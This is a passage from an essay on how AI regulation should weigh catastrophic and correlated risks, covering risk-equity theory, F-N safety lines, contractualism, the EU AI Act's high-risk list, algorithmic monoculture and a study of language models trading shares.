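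Bommier and Zuber's rule avoids this reversal. A person whose fate is fixed multiplies the product by the same factor under every option, so the ranking stays the same. But other people's fates can affect the ranking if they depend on the same chance event. Suppose the second person in Diamond's example will live on heads and die on tails, and a doctor can arrange for the first person to survive on heads or on tails, but not both. The first person has an even chance of surviving either way, and the second is unaffected. Under the rule, the doctor should still choose tails, so that somebody always survives.

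A defender can reasonably accept this result, because no rule can take account of whether harms coincide without taking account of how one person's fate lines up with another's. The reversal caused by the 10,000 is harder to accept, and it gives a defender reason to prefer Bommier and Zuber's rule to the power score, or at least to count only people who could be affected by the same fault.

### Sharing risk fairly

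Keeney's 1980 paper, *Equity and Public Risk*, also contains a theorem showing that sharing risk fairly can conflict with avoiding catastrophes. Suppose people's risks are independent, and a policy moves some risk from one person to another who is in less danger, without making the second person the more endangered of the two. The expected number of deaths stays the same, but the distribution of deaths always becomes more catastrophic.

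Stefánsson's example has two doctors, Ann and Bob. Under one option, Ann is certain to die, which is as unfair as possible, but exactly one person dies. Under the other, each has an independent 50% chance of dying, which is fairer but creates a 25% chance that the village loses both its doctors. In general, when risks are independent, a person with probability p of dying adds p(1 − p) to the variance in the number of deaths. This quantity rises steeply when p is near 0 and falls steeply when p is near 1, so moving two people's probabilities closer together without changing their sum raises the variance.

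Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, show that the conflict between sharing risk fairly and avoiding catastrophe can disappear if the policy also changes how the risks are correlated. Suppose one person has a 1/2 chance of dying and another a 1/4 chance, independently, so that both die with probability 1/8. A policy gives each of them a 3/8 chance. If their risks remain independent, both die with probability 9/64, slightly more than before. If the policy makes the correlation about −0.07, that probability is 1/8 again, so equalizing the risks makes it more likely that both die only when the new correlation is above that level. With a correlation of −0.6 they never both die, and with a correlation of 1 they both die with probability 3/8.

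Technology can easily make people's risks more equal but also more correlated. Bernard and colleagues imagine a better navigation system for cars that makes bad drivers nearly as safe as good ones, but a software bug could now crash all the cars on the same day. An AI system that replaces many officials of uneven quality might similarly give every applicant the same chance of an error while making those errors more likely to occur together.

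Keeney's conflict is real, but its effect is tiny compared with that of a shared fault. Suppose half the clients in the million-person office have no risk of a wrongful denial and the other half have a 2 in 1,000 risk. If the errors are independent, the variance in the number of wrongful denials is 998. Giving everyone an independent 1 in 1,000 risk raises it to 999, while a single fault with a 1 in 1,000 chance of affecting everyone at once raises it to 999 million. A regulator could therefore share risk evenly and still avoid almost all the danger of joint failure by keeping errors independent. For the cases where the conflict remains, Keeney and Winkler built a model in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* that includes loss of life, fairness in people's chances and fairness in the outcome. The model trades the conflicting goals off against each other, like cost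 against safety, and makes neither absolute.

### When nobody knows the probability

Everything so far assumes known probabilities. Stefánsson points out that Keeney's definition can't classify a risk without them, and lists artificial intelligence among the risks that lack precise figures. A regulator who wanted to treat risks that are "more catastrophic" in Keeney's sense specially would therefore learn nothing from the definition about how to treat AI.

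Not knowing the probabilities may still be a better reason for extra caution than any power score. An office with independent errors makes about 1,000 of them every month, so an auditor who checked the cases could soon estimate the error rate closely. But if the office instead has a rare shared fault, it makes no errors until the fault occurs and it wrongly denies everyone. If the monthly chance of the fault is 1 in 1,000, the office has an 89% chance of going ten years without a failure. If the chance is 1 in 100, it still has a 30% chance of doing so. After a decade of perfect results, the regulator therefore can't rule out a fault ten times as likely as it supposed.

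Stefánsson describes several rules for such cases, depending on how much the decision-maker knows. If a regulator can at least estimate a range for the chance of the fault, it can judge each option by its worst expected result within that range. If the monthly chance is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the regulator would assume that the office exposed to the fault makes 10,000 wrongful denials a month on average, compared with 1,000 for the office with independent errors. Stefánsson considers this rule arguably too cautious and mentions a softer version that also gives some weight to the best case.

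An advocate of counting only expected harm can accept part of this argument. If the regulator thinks that 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 are equally likely to be the true chance, the average is 0.37%, or 3,700 expected denials a month. The office with the shared fault then counts for nearly four times as much as the other, without any extra weight. The two views disagree only if the regulator refuses to average because it has no basis for treating the three figures as equally likely. Stefánsson notes that experts who guess the probability of human extinction from AI would readily admit they are guessing, and one might doubt the wisdom of relying on the exact figure.

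With no information about probabilities, the regulator might compare only the worst possible outcomes. But a million independent errors could in principle all happen in the same month, so both offices have the same worst outcome, and this comparison gives no reason to prefer either. Stefánsson also suggests waiting for better evidence or choosing an option that is easy to change later. For AI, this would favour releasing a system in stages and keeping the old one running, which limits the harm from a shared fault without requiring an estimate of how likely it is.

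A regulator might also ignore risks below some very low probability. Stefánsson warns that this can go wrong when many small risks add up, as with a set of chemicals that are each safe enough to ignore but dangerous together. If an AI system has 50 unrelated faults, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a joint failure in a given month, the chance of at least one joint failure that month is about 1 in 400.

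### Lines on a graph

Safety regulators have used extra weight for decades, mostly for chemical plants, transport and other industrial hazards. Their usual tool is the F-N curve. An engineer lists the accidents that could happen at a site, estimating how often each would happen and how many people it would kill. For each number N, the engineer adds up the frequencies of all accidents that would kill N or more people, and plots the total F against N. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them multiplies by ten. The regulator then draws an F-N line, a limit that the curve must stay under:

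F(N) ≤ C / N^a

The constant *C* sets the height of the line, and *a* sets how steeply it falls. With a slope of 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, calls this risk neutral, because the line allows a single possible accident the same expected number of deaths per year whatever its size. With a slope of 2, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times as rare. An AI law that defines a catastrophe by a number of deaths sets only a size, while an F-N line also limits how often accidents of each size may occur.

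*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), proposes a single limit instead of a line of limits for accidents of different sizes. Under it, the risk from a major industrial site is intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived close to a group of industrial installations. After improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable, so the national limit is based on a political decision about one place. HSE warns that its criteria may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

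The Netherlands drew a steeper line. A decree on transport routes for dangerous goods, which Staatsblad (2013), the Dutch official gazette, printed in full, set a guide value of 1 in 10,000 a year for accidents killing ten or more people, and 1 in a million for those killing 100 or more. That is a slope of 2. The table extends both criteria to other sizes, and also shows a slope of 2 through the British point:

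| Deaths in one accident | British point, slope 1 | British point, slope 2 | Dutch line, slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | once in 1,000 years | once in 200 years | once in 10,000 years |
| 100 or more | once in 10,000 years | once in 20,000 years | once in 1 million years |
| 1,000 or more | once in 100,000 years | once in 2 million years | once in 100 million years |

One criterion is for industrial sites and the other for transport routes, so the slopes are easier to compare than the heights. The Dutch line is ten times stricter than the British one with a slope of 1 at ten deaths, and 1,000 times stricter at 1,000 deaths. The middle column shows that a steeper line through the same point is stricter above 50 deaths but more lenient below, and allows accidents with ten deaths five times as often. A regulator that wants to be stricter on large failures without being more lenient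 on small ones has to lower part of the line instead of just tilting it.

Neither country treated its criterion as an absolute limit. HSE calls its figures guidelines. According to Omgevingsweb, a Dutch website on environmental law, an authority in the Netherlands could depart from the guide value for groups if it gave reasons, but the limit on risk at a particular place was binding.

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object that such lines can lead to unreasonable conclusions and inconsistent decisions. This can happen because a site fails if its curve crosses the line at any point, however low it is elsewhere. For example, if the line passes through the British point with a slope of 1, a site fails if its only possible accident would kill exactly 100 people and has a frequency of 1.1 in 10,000 a year. That site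 has 0.011 expected deaths a year. A site whose curve lies exactly on the line from one death to 1,000 passes, although it has 0.075 expected deaths a year, almost seven times as many.

A plant can even pass the lines because its engineers know less about its risks. Suppose they know it could have one of two accidents, but not which. One would kill ten people with a frequency of 1.5 in 1,000 a year, and the other would kill 1,000 people with a frequency of 1.5 in 100,000 a year. Either would break the limit. But if the engineers think the two possibilities are equally likely, they halve both frequencies and the plant passes, even though the regulator would reject it if they knew which accident it could have.

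Evans and Verlander would replace the line with a single figure, the average harm from accidents, where harm can grow faster than the number of deaths. This removes both inconsistencies and still lets the regulator give large accidents extra weight, but the regulator would again have to choose an exponent. Rheinberger and Treich agree that limits like that line lack a good theoretical basis.

HSE later moved towards expected harm. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since-withdrawn advice to inspectors of major hazard sites, says that research had cast doubt on building an explicit aversion to scale into the mathematics, so it preferred to measure expected deaths. Large accidents could still get extra weight through the law on costs, because a British operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes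 legal guidance that this judgement should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". The withdrawn guidance suggests that operators might have to spend up to ten times the benefit when the risk is close to intolerable. This approach seems more workable for AI than an F-N line because it doesn't need a frequency for every size of failure, but it leaves a lot to the inspector's judgement.

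### Counting the people in a building

Some older safety rules grade the places they protect by how many people they hold, without estimating how many would die. Staatsblad's *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (2004), a Dutch decree on sites with dangerous substances, divided nearby buildings into two classes. Both classes had the same risk figure, a 1 in a million chance per year that someone who stayed there constantly and without protection would die from an accident at the site. Authorities had to observe this figure as a limit for "vulnerable" buildings, but only had to take it into account for "limited vulnerable" ones.

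Size often decided the class. An office or hotel with more than 1,500 square metres of floor space was classed as vulnerable, and a smaller one usually wasn't. A campsite was vulnerable if it was meant for more than 50 people staying several days. Houses were vulnerable too, unless there were no more than two per hectare. Hospitals, schools and homes for the elderly were in this stricter class however few people they held. The decree thus gave the number of people exposed a legal effect without using an exponent or a probability for each size of accident. The drawback was a sharp cut-off, since a hotel of 1,499 square metres poses practically the same problem as one of 1,501.

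## The case for classifying by what happens to each person

The Dutch decree put a hospital in the stricter class even if it had only a few patients. On the third view, AI law should similarly put a system in a strict class if one of its decisions can seriously harm the person it concerns, for example through a wrongful arrest or denial of benefits. The system would stay in that class no matter how many people it reaches.

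Everyone can agree that a wrongful arrest is equally bad for the person arrested whether or not it also happens to thousands of others. On the third view, the class also should not become stricter as the number of people affected grows, so the benefits office belongs in the same class whether it has 100 clients or a million, even though it makes 10,000 times as many errors with a million.

### Comparing complaints one at a time

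The best philosophical support for this view comes from contractualism, a moral theory developed by T. M. Scanlon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, an act is wrong under this theory if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People can object to a principle only because of what it means for them personally, and they can't add other people's objections to their own. Whether an objection is reasonable depends on how it compares with each other person's objection to the alternatives.

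*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) describes a choice between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing a large number of other people a mild headache. For a utilitarian, some number of headaches outweighs Ann's life. A contractualist saves Ann however many headaches there are, because no single person with a headache has a complaint nearly as strong as hers.

The same contrast could arise with an AI system. Suppose automated identity checks would save each of a million travellers ten minutes but put one innocent person in jail for a year. The total time saved would be 19 years, so someone who added up the hours would introduce the checks. With only 10,000 travellers, the total would be 69 days, and the same person would reject them. Adding up can therefore make a serious harm seem acceptable because the system reaches more people. A contractualist would reject the checks in both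 cases, because they compare one person's year in jail with another person's ten minutes in a queue.

People can also object to how a principle treats them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a rule that distributes burdens by race may leave its victims no worse off than a lottery would, but it fails to respect them. On this view, a discriminatory hiring tool is a serious matter even at a firm with a dozen applicants.

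### One swimmer or five

The strongest objection to contractualism is that the number of people affected sometimes plainly matters. In an example by the philosopher John Taurek, five swimmers are trapped on one rock and a sixth on another, and a lifeguard has time to reach only one rock before the tide drowns whoever is left. Each swimmer has the same complaint about being left to die. If complaints can't be added together, tossing a coin seems fairest because it gives everyone an even chance, but most people think the lifeguard should save the five.

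Some contractualists accept the coin toss. Others reply that the claims of one swimmer on each rock cancel each other out, which leaves four swimmers whose claims nothing balances, and that a lifeguard who tossed a coin would be ignoring those four. This argument lets numbers break a tie between equally serious complaints. It also suggests that a regulator could sensibly set duties by how seriously a system can harm each person, and use numbers to decide where to inspect first. Two police forces that use the same kind of facial recognition would have the same duties, but an inspector with time to visit only one should go where the system could cause more wrongful arrests.

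Tie-breaking doesn't help when the complaints are slightly unequal. The encyclopedia describes a case, based on the philosopher Derek Parfit's work, in which either one person suffers agony for a hundred years or a million people suffer it for a hundred years minus a day. If we compare complaints one at a time, the single person's is the strongest, so we should let the million suffer, which is very hard to accept. A contractualist could treat the two complaints as practically equal and then spare the larger group, but an extra day of agony is terrible, and it isn't clear when a difference becomes small enough to ignore.

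Parfit thought that contractualists had misidentified the problem with adding up different people's burdens. Suppose Blue will suffer 100 days of pain and many other people 10 days each, and we can spare either Blue all her pain or the others all theirs. Most of us would help Blue. Now suppose everyone will suffer 100 days, and we can spare either Blue all 100 days or everyone, including her, 10 days. Blue's individual complaint is still the strongest, but helping only her now seems clearly wrong. Parfit concluded that Blue had priority in the first case because she was so much worse off than the others. If Parfit is right, a regulator could give extra priority to severe harms and still add up harms across people, so the number of people a system affects would count towards its risk class.

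### Chances and victims

A risk class has to account for the chance of harm, and contractualists disagree about how to compare complaints when nobody knows who will suffer. Rüger describes an example from Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), in which a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. A riskier vaccine gives each child an independent 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.

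If the riskier vaccine is used, some children will almost certainly die, about 1,000 on average. An ex post contractualist considers the complaints people will have once the outcome is known, and so chooses the vaccine that paralyses a leg, because death is much worse. Frick's ex ante version discounts each child's complaint by how unlikely the harm is. On a scale where full health is 10, life with a paralysed leg is 8 and death is 0, the riskier vaccine is worth 9.99 to each child in advance. For each child, someone who cared only about that child would choose it. Rüger reports that Scanlon originally took the ex post approach but has since changed his position and credits Frick.

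Frick's approach supports the third view, because each client's complaint about the chance of a wrongful denial is equally strong whether the benefits office has 100 clients or a million.

Under the ex post approach, the number of people affected matters again. If errors are independent, an office with 100 clients has about a 10% chance of wrongly denying at least one of them in a given month. With 1,000 clients the chance is 63%, and with a million it is practically certain. If the regulator weights the worst complaint by the chance that anyone will have it, the larger office looks much more dangerous. Oddly, this method also favours a shared fault over independent errors, because the shared fault leaves 999 months in 1,000 without a victim.

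With enough people, almost any activity will harm someone. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2015), Fried argues that principles that really avoid adding up harms would rule out all action if applied to ordinary conduct that carries some risk. Frick's version avoids that result, but *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) points out that a contractualism based only on expected outcomes may be hard to tell apart from cost-benefit analysis.

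Rüger's main counterexample supports this worry. A villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes a bystander choose whether he kills Zeta, whose box is made of weaker, ordinary glass, or disfigures the other 25, leaving them with lives at 9.5 on the scale. A contractualist should save Zeta. But if the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the weak one, each hostage's prospects are worth 9.62 if the villain kills one person and 9.52 if he disfigures 25. The ex ante approach then favors letting Zeta die, so 25 smaller harms outweigh a death, just as they might for a utilitarian. Rüger recommends an amended ex post approach instead. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that the ex ante version can't explain why victims of useful but risky practices should receive compensation.

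For AI, it matters a lot whether someone could have known who the victims would be. Frick would reject a vaccine that saved 999,000 children but was certain to fail for 1,000 others because of their genes, if doctors knew who those 1,000 were. Rüger objects that, on this view, the same vaccine would become acceptable if a computer failure erased the names. Similarly, if a benefits system always misjudged people with irregular earnings, a provider who had never tested for this could say that every client had the same small chance of an error. Frick can partly answer this objection, because he excuses such ignorance only when it would cost too much to find out. A regulator could therefore require providers to look for such groups before relying on an average error rate.

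Reach can also matter to a contractualist when many decisions affect the same person. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) still thinks that morality depends on what we can justify to one another, though he now sees serious problems in his own formulation. He notes that the actions of many people can have a serious combined effect on someone even if each effect is trivial, and that a contractualist can add these effects up because they all fall within one life.

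Suppose someone applies for ten jobs and has a 1 in 10 chance of a wrongful rejection each time. If the employers' tools err independently, the chance of ten wrongful rejections is 1 in 10 billion. If all ten employers use the same tool and it gives the applicant the same result every time, the chance is 1 in 10. The expected number of wrongful rejections is one in both cases, but being shut out of every job is probably far more than ten times as bad as losing one. So a contractualist, who doesn't add up different people's complaints, still has a reason to care about correlated errors.

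### A list of intended uses

Most of the EU AI Act's high-risk list fits the third view. Article 6 classifies AI as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the AI is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, and the law requires an outside body to assess that product. The second is when the AI is meant for a use listed in Annex III, in areas such as education, employment, access to essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and the courts. The intended use decides the class, so a tool for filtering job applications is high-risk whether one firm uses it or a thousand do.

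A provider can avoid classification under the second route by showing that its system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. None of the grounds for this exemption concerns how many people the system affects. Scale does matter for some entries on the list, notably safety components in water and electricity supply, whose failure could endanger a whole city. It matters more directly in the Act's separate systemic-risk tier for general-purpose models.

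The number of people affected matters to the high-risk list, Annex III, mainly when the European Commission wants to change it. Under Article 7, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, a new use must fall within one of the areas already listed and pose at least as great a risk as the uses already there. To judge that risk, the Commission must consider how much people use such systems or are likely to, how autonomously the systems act, whether a human can override them, and what harm they have done.

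Another criterion is the potential extent of the harm, including its intensity and whether it can "affect multiple persons" or fall disproportionately on one group. The word "or" means that harm to a small group can count even if few people are harmed overall. The remaining criteria mostly describe an individual's position. The Commission must ask whether people depend on the outcome and can realistically opt out, whether they are vulnerable because of their age or circumstances, and whether someone could easily reverse the result. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. The Commission must also consider the system's benefits and whether existing law already offers redress.

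Article 7 doesn't assign weights to its criteria, so a use that affects few people could still qualify as high-risk if the harm is severe and hard to escape. The Commission applies the criteria to uses rather than individual products. If it added a new kind of benefits assessment because millions of people were subject to it, the high-risk duties would also apply to a product with a single small customer.

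These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Systems already on the market by the relevant date have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

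This transitional rule is largely unrelated to reach. According to the regulation's preamble, the exemption covers a whole type and model of system. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool before December 2027, it can sell thousands more afterwards without taking on the high-risk duties, as long as it doesn't change the design.

### A list or a score?

*Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024) argues that the Act doesn't really classify by risk, because it relies on a closed list of typical uses and doesn't assess how dangerous a particular system is. The list can therefore cover a harmless tool that looks for duplicate records, and its provider has to show that it deserves an exemption. Robots that talk to elderly people in care, however, may escape the high-risk duties if they don't qualify as medical devices. Ebers acknowledges funding from CCIA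 Europe, a technology industry association, but says the research was independent.

Ebers also found no official explanation of how legislators had applied the criteria in Article 7 to choose the original areas. The Commission admitted that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. Ebers regards the list as largely a political compromise. He wants the Commission to base its classifications on evidence, and to weigh a system's benefits separately from its risks instead of treating them as one criterion among many.

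In *AI Risk Assessment*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues propose a more radical change, based on a May 2023 draft of the Act. Their method, borrowed from climate change research, combines the source of a hazard, the people and values exposed to it, their vulnerability, and the measures that already protect them. The assessor also looks at how these factors interact. For example, unrepresentative data may do more damage when the model is also badly fitted. A further test is whether the burdens of a risk class are proportionate to the rights and interests they protect. The same system could fall into any of the Act's four classes, depending on how and where someone uses it.

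A score of this kind could easily account for reach, since a system used by a thousand employers exposes more people than one used by a single firm. But such a score would make the law less predictable. A provider has to know a system's class early, because the high-risk duties affect how it chooses data and documents its work. If the class depended on each use, a hiring tool might be high-risk for one customer and not for another, or change class as sales grew. The current list isn't perfectly predictable either, since providers have to judge for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. Novelli and colleagues consider their method more feasible for disputing a classification or for a company's internal risk management than for replacing the Act's categories.

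Scoring could also leave small groups with less protection. Suppose one system assesses a million benefit claims with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a wrongful denial, and another decides on treatment for 200 people with a rare disease and is wrong 1 time in 10. The expected number of errors is 1,000 for the first system and 20 for the second, but each patient is 100 times as likely as each claimant to suffer an error. If the score depended mainly on totals, the treatment system could end up in a laxer class. Novelli and colleagues could avoid this by giving vulnerability enough weight, but then the classification would depend heavily on how the assessor chose the weights.

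Ebers also gives a reason for caution about scoring. He warns that because risk analysis usually looks at society as a whole, it can dismiss even immense harms to individuals. He also doubts that violations of fundamental rights can be ranked from trivial to serious. These points are in some tension with his call for a more thorough comparison of risks and benefits. They are close to the contractualist's reason for denying that sparing a million people a short queue could justify a year in jail.

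### A street and a city

American constitutional law gives people different protections depending on whether a decision affects a few people or many. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city had charged landowners for paving the street next to their property. The US Supreme Court held that, before the charge became final, the owners had a right to a hearing where they could argue their case and, if necessary, present evidence.

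Seven years later, in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization*, the Court found no such right when Colorado officials ordered a 40% increase in the valuation of all taxable property in Denver. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that when a rule applies to more than a few people, giving everyone a direct voice in it is impractical, and that they are protected instead by their power over the people who make the rule.

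An owner could lose as much money from the valuation as from the paving charge. Someone who wants reach to affect the risk class can therefore argue that individual hearings disappear when a mistake would hurt the most people, so stricter checks beforehand must replace them. This argument may be even stronger for AI, because benefit claimants have no vote on the company that updates a model, whereas Colorado voters could put pressure on the officials who raised the valuation.

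Supporters of the third view can reply that the two cases differ in more than the number of people affected. Holmes also observed that the paving charge had affected each owner on individual grounds, whereas the valuation order raised everyone's valuation by the same percentage. When a decision depends on facts about one person, that person can have a right to a hearing even if a very large number of others face the same kind of decision. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required officials to offer a hearing before they cut off someone's welfare payments, even though millions of Americans received welfare.

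Many automated decisions have features of both Denver cases. Robodebt applied one averaging rule to everybody, like the valuation order, but each debt depended on that person's earnings, like the paving charge. A hearing could have shown that someone owed nothing, but it would have done little for people who trusted the government's figures and paid without asking for one. Only a check of the averaging rule itself could have protected them.

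## The case for regulating dependence on the same systems

Robodebt had a single rule to check because one government ran it. Suppose instead that 1,000 towns each buy their own benefits software and each assess 1,000 people, but every product uses the same language model to read payslips. Each product reaches few people and may pass its tests with an ordinary error rate. But if the model misreads a new payslip format, people in all 1,000 towns could lose money in the same month. The fourth view is about dangers like this one, which separate checks of each product would miss.

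The legal scholar Kolt makes a similar point about large-scale harms from AI, which he thinks arise from complex social and technical systems interacting rather than from a single technology. Financial regulators have begun to worry about this too. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) describes European Central Bank research which found that AI could expose institutions to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks. This is a difficulty for a law like the EU AI Act, whose high-risk list considers what each system is for but not whether it relies on the same systems as others.

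### A better algorithm and worse hiring

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The usual worry is that they will all fail at once when conditions change, as a single crop can when disease hits. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do damage even when nothing unusual happens.

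In their model, two firms each hire one person. A random draw decides which firm chooses first, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use a ranking by its own recruiters, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or buy a more accurate ranking produced by an algorithm. If both firms buy it, they get the same ranking.

Suppose three people apply and only one, Maria, would be good at the job. Each firm's recruiters rank her first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. Otherwise she is equally likely to come second or third, and the other two appear in random order. The table gives the chance that a firm hires Maria.

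| This firm uses | Rival uses its own recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own recruiters | 44% | 40.5% |
| The algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

A firm is more likely to hire Maria if it uses the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both firms use it, each firm's chance of hiring her falls from 44% to 42.5%, and the chance that either hires her falls from 88% to 85%.

The reason is that applicants get only one evaluation when firms share a ranking. If two firms use the same algorithm, both miss Maria whenever it ranks her third, which happens 15% of the time. With separate recruiters, the firm that chooses first misses her 40% of the time, but the second firm prefers her to the other remaining applicant in 70% of those cases, so both firms miss her only 12% of the time.

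In this example, the trap exists when the algorithm is right between about 67% and 76% of the time. Below that range, at least one firm would rather keep its recruiters, and above it, both firms gain by sharing the algorithm.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved a general version under two conditions. The first is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top candidate is better on average than its second. The second is that the firm choosing second does better when its competitor uses a less accurate ranking. When both conditions hold, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt and that leaves both worse off.

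The conditions hold in some standard models of how people make ranking mistakes, but not all. In one model, sharing has no effect, and in a simulation of another with 15 candidates, a firm did better by copying its competitor's ranking. The losses can also be small. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one example where hiring quality falls by about 4%, and another, with three firms, where each firm's result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that welfare can improve drastically when firms account for their competitors' choices instead of just following the algorithm.

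The model is still a problem for anyone who assesses systems separately. An inspector who tested the algorithm alone would find that it beats the recruiters by 70% to 60% and approve it for both firms, even though the average result gets worse when both use it. Someone who counts only expected harm should therefore care about this too.

### The regulator's dilemma

Banks offer an older example of a conflict between what is safest for each institution and what is safest for all of them. A bank that spreads its money over several kinds of asset lowers its own chance of failure. But if many banks spread their money in similar ways, they may become more likely to fail together. Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) call this conflict the regulator's dilemma.

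Suppose there are two banks and two assets. In any year, each asset has a 10% chance of losing 30% of its value and a 1% chance of losing 80%, independently of the other. A bank fails if it loses more than 20% of what it holds.

| What the banks hold | Chance that a given bank fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| One asset each, not the same one | 11% | 1.2% |
| Half of each asset, for both banks | 3% | 3% |
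| A different pair of assets each, out of four | 3% | 0.09% |

If two banks each split their money equally between the same two assets, a 30% fall in one asset costs each bank only 15%, which it can survive. But an 80% fall costs each bank 40%, which brings down both banks instead of one. Splitting the money reduces each bank's risk of failure by almost three-quarters but more than doubles the chance that both fail.

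A regulator who judges by expected failures should still prefer the second row to the first, since it averages 0.06 failures a year rather than 0.22. To prefer the first row, the regulator would have to consider a double failure more than 11 times as bad as a single one, which is possible if the country has only two banks. The third row avoids this trade-off, but it needs more assets whose risks are independent, and those may be hard to find in a crisis.

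AI could create a similar dilemma. A hospital will probably make fewer mistakes if it consults three language models instead of one. But if every hospital consults the same three, they will likely share the mistakes that remain, even though each has done what an inspector would want.

### The limit of variety

The obvious remedy is to use many different systems so that their errors cancel out. How well this works depends on the correlation between the errors. Write s² for the variance of one system's error and r for the correlation between any two systems' errors. The variances and covariances add up as they did for the benefits office, and averaging divides the total by m², so the variance of the average error is

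[ms² + m(m−1)rs²] / m² = s²[r + (1−r)/m]

As m grows, the second term inside the brackets shrinks towards zero but the first stays where it is. With a correlation of 0.3, the variance never falls below 30% of one system's variance, no matter how many systems there are:

| Number of systems | Variance left if r = 0 | Variance left if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 65% |
| 5 | 20% | 44% |
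| 10 | 10% | 37% |
| 100 | 1% | 30.7% |

If the errors of different systems have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation of their average error never falls below about 55% of a single system's, however many systems are averaged. Finding systems that differ more can therefore help more than adding systems. Averaging two systems with independent errors reduces the error variance to 50% of a single system's, while averaging ten systems whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 reduces it only to 55%.

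The formula applies to errors that can be averaged, such as those in price estimates. A job applicant usually cares more about the chance that every employer's tool rejects them. If two tools each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, both will reject 1% of them when the errors are independent and 3.7% when the errors have a correlation of 0.3.

### Seven models in a market

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) looked for this limit in language models that trade shares. They gave seven models 64 scenarios that differed in the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' opinions. Each model responded to each scenario five times, and the researchers averaged its answers.

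Models that buy a share because it is cheap will behave alike, and that similarity is no cause for concern. To exclude it, Ross and colleagues used regression to estimate how strongly each model responded to the gap between price and value. They called this response corrective because it pushes the price towards the true value. They then subtracted it from what the model did. For example, if a model usually buys 20 shares when the gap is $20 but this time buys 14, the non-corrective remainder is −6. They then measured how closely these remainders matched for each of the 21 pairs of models.

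The remainders matched more closely in pairs of more capable models, whether the researchers measured capability by a test of knowledge and reasoning or by ratings from people who compare chatbots' answers. Capability and having the same provider together explained 58% of the variation between pairs when capability was measured by the test, and 48% when it was measured by the ratings. Having the same provider made no significant difference. Averaging over more models reduced the variance of the remainder from 0.021 for one model to a floor of about 0.010, which implies a correlation of nearly 0.5 between models' remainders.

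To explain why capability matters more than the provider, Ross and colleagues suggest that stronger models, trained on overlapping data, may learn to detect the same features of a situation. Training models to give answers that people like might also push them towards similar responses. The study doesn't test either explanation. If the pattern is general, though, buying from several suppliers would do little to make the best models' errors independent.

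The 21 pairs behind this result come from only seven models, so they are far from 21 independent pieces of evidence. The appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies. If the seven were among these, only three pairs had the same provider, which is too few to rule out a sizeable effect of sharing one. The remainder also includes any response to trends or analysts' opinions, and some of those responses may be sensible, so it isn't the same as error. Stronger models may simply agree more often about how much weight to give an analyst's warning.

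The researchers then simulated a market for a single stock to see the effects of such agreement. The stock's true value began at 100, jumped to 120 about a third of the way through 100 rounds, and fell to 90 about two-thirds of the way through. In each simulation, many separate traders ran on the same language model, alongside "noise traders" that bought and sold at random. The price rose when traders as a group were net buyers and fell when they were net sellers.

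When the models had roughly accurate information about the true value, the price stayed closer to it the more random traders they replaced. With no random traders left, the average distance from the true value was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, did worst because it traded most cautiously when the price was wrong.

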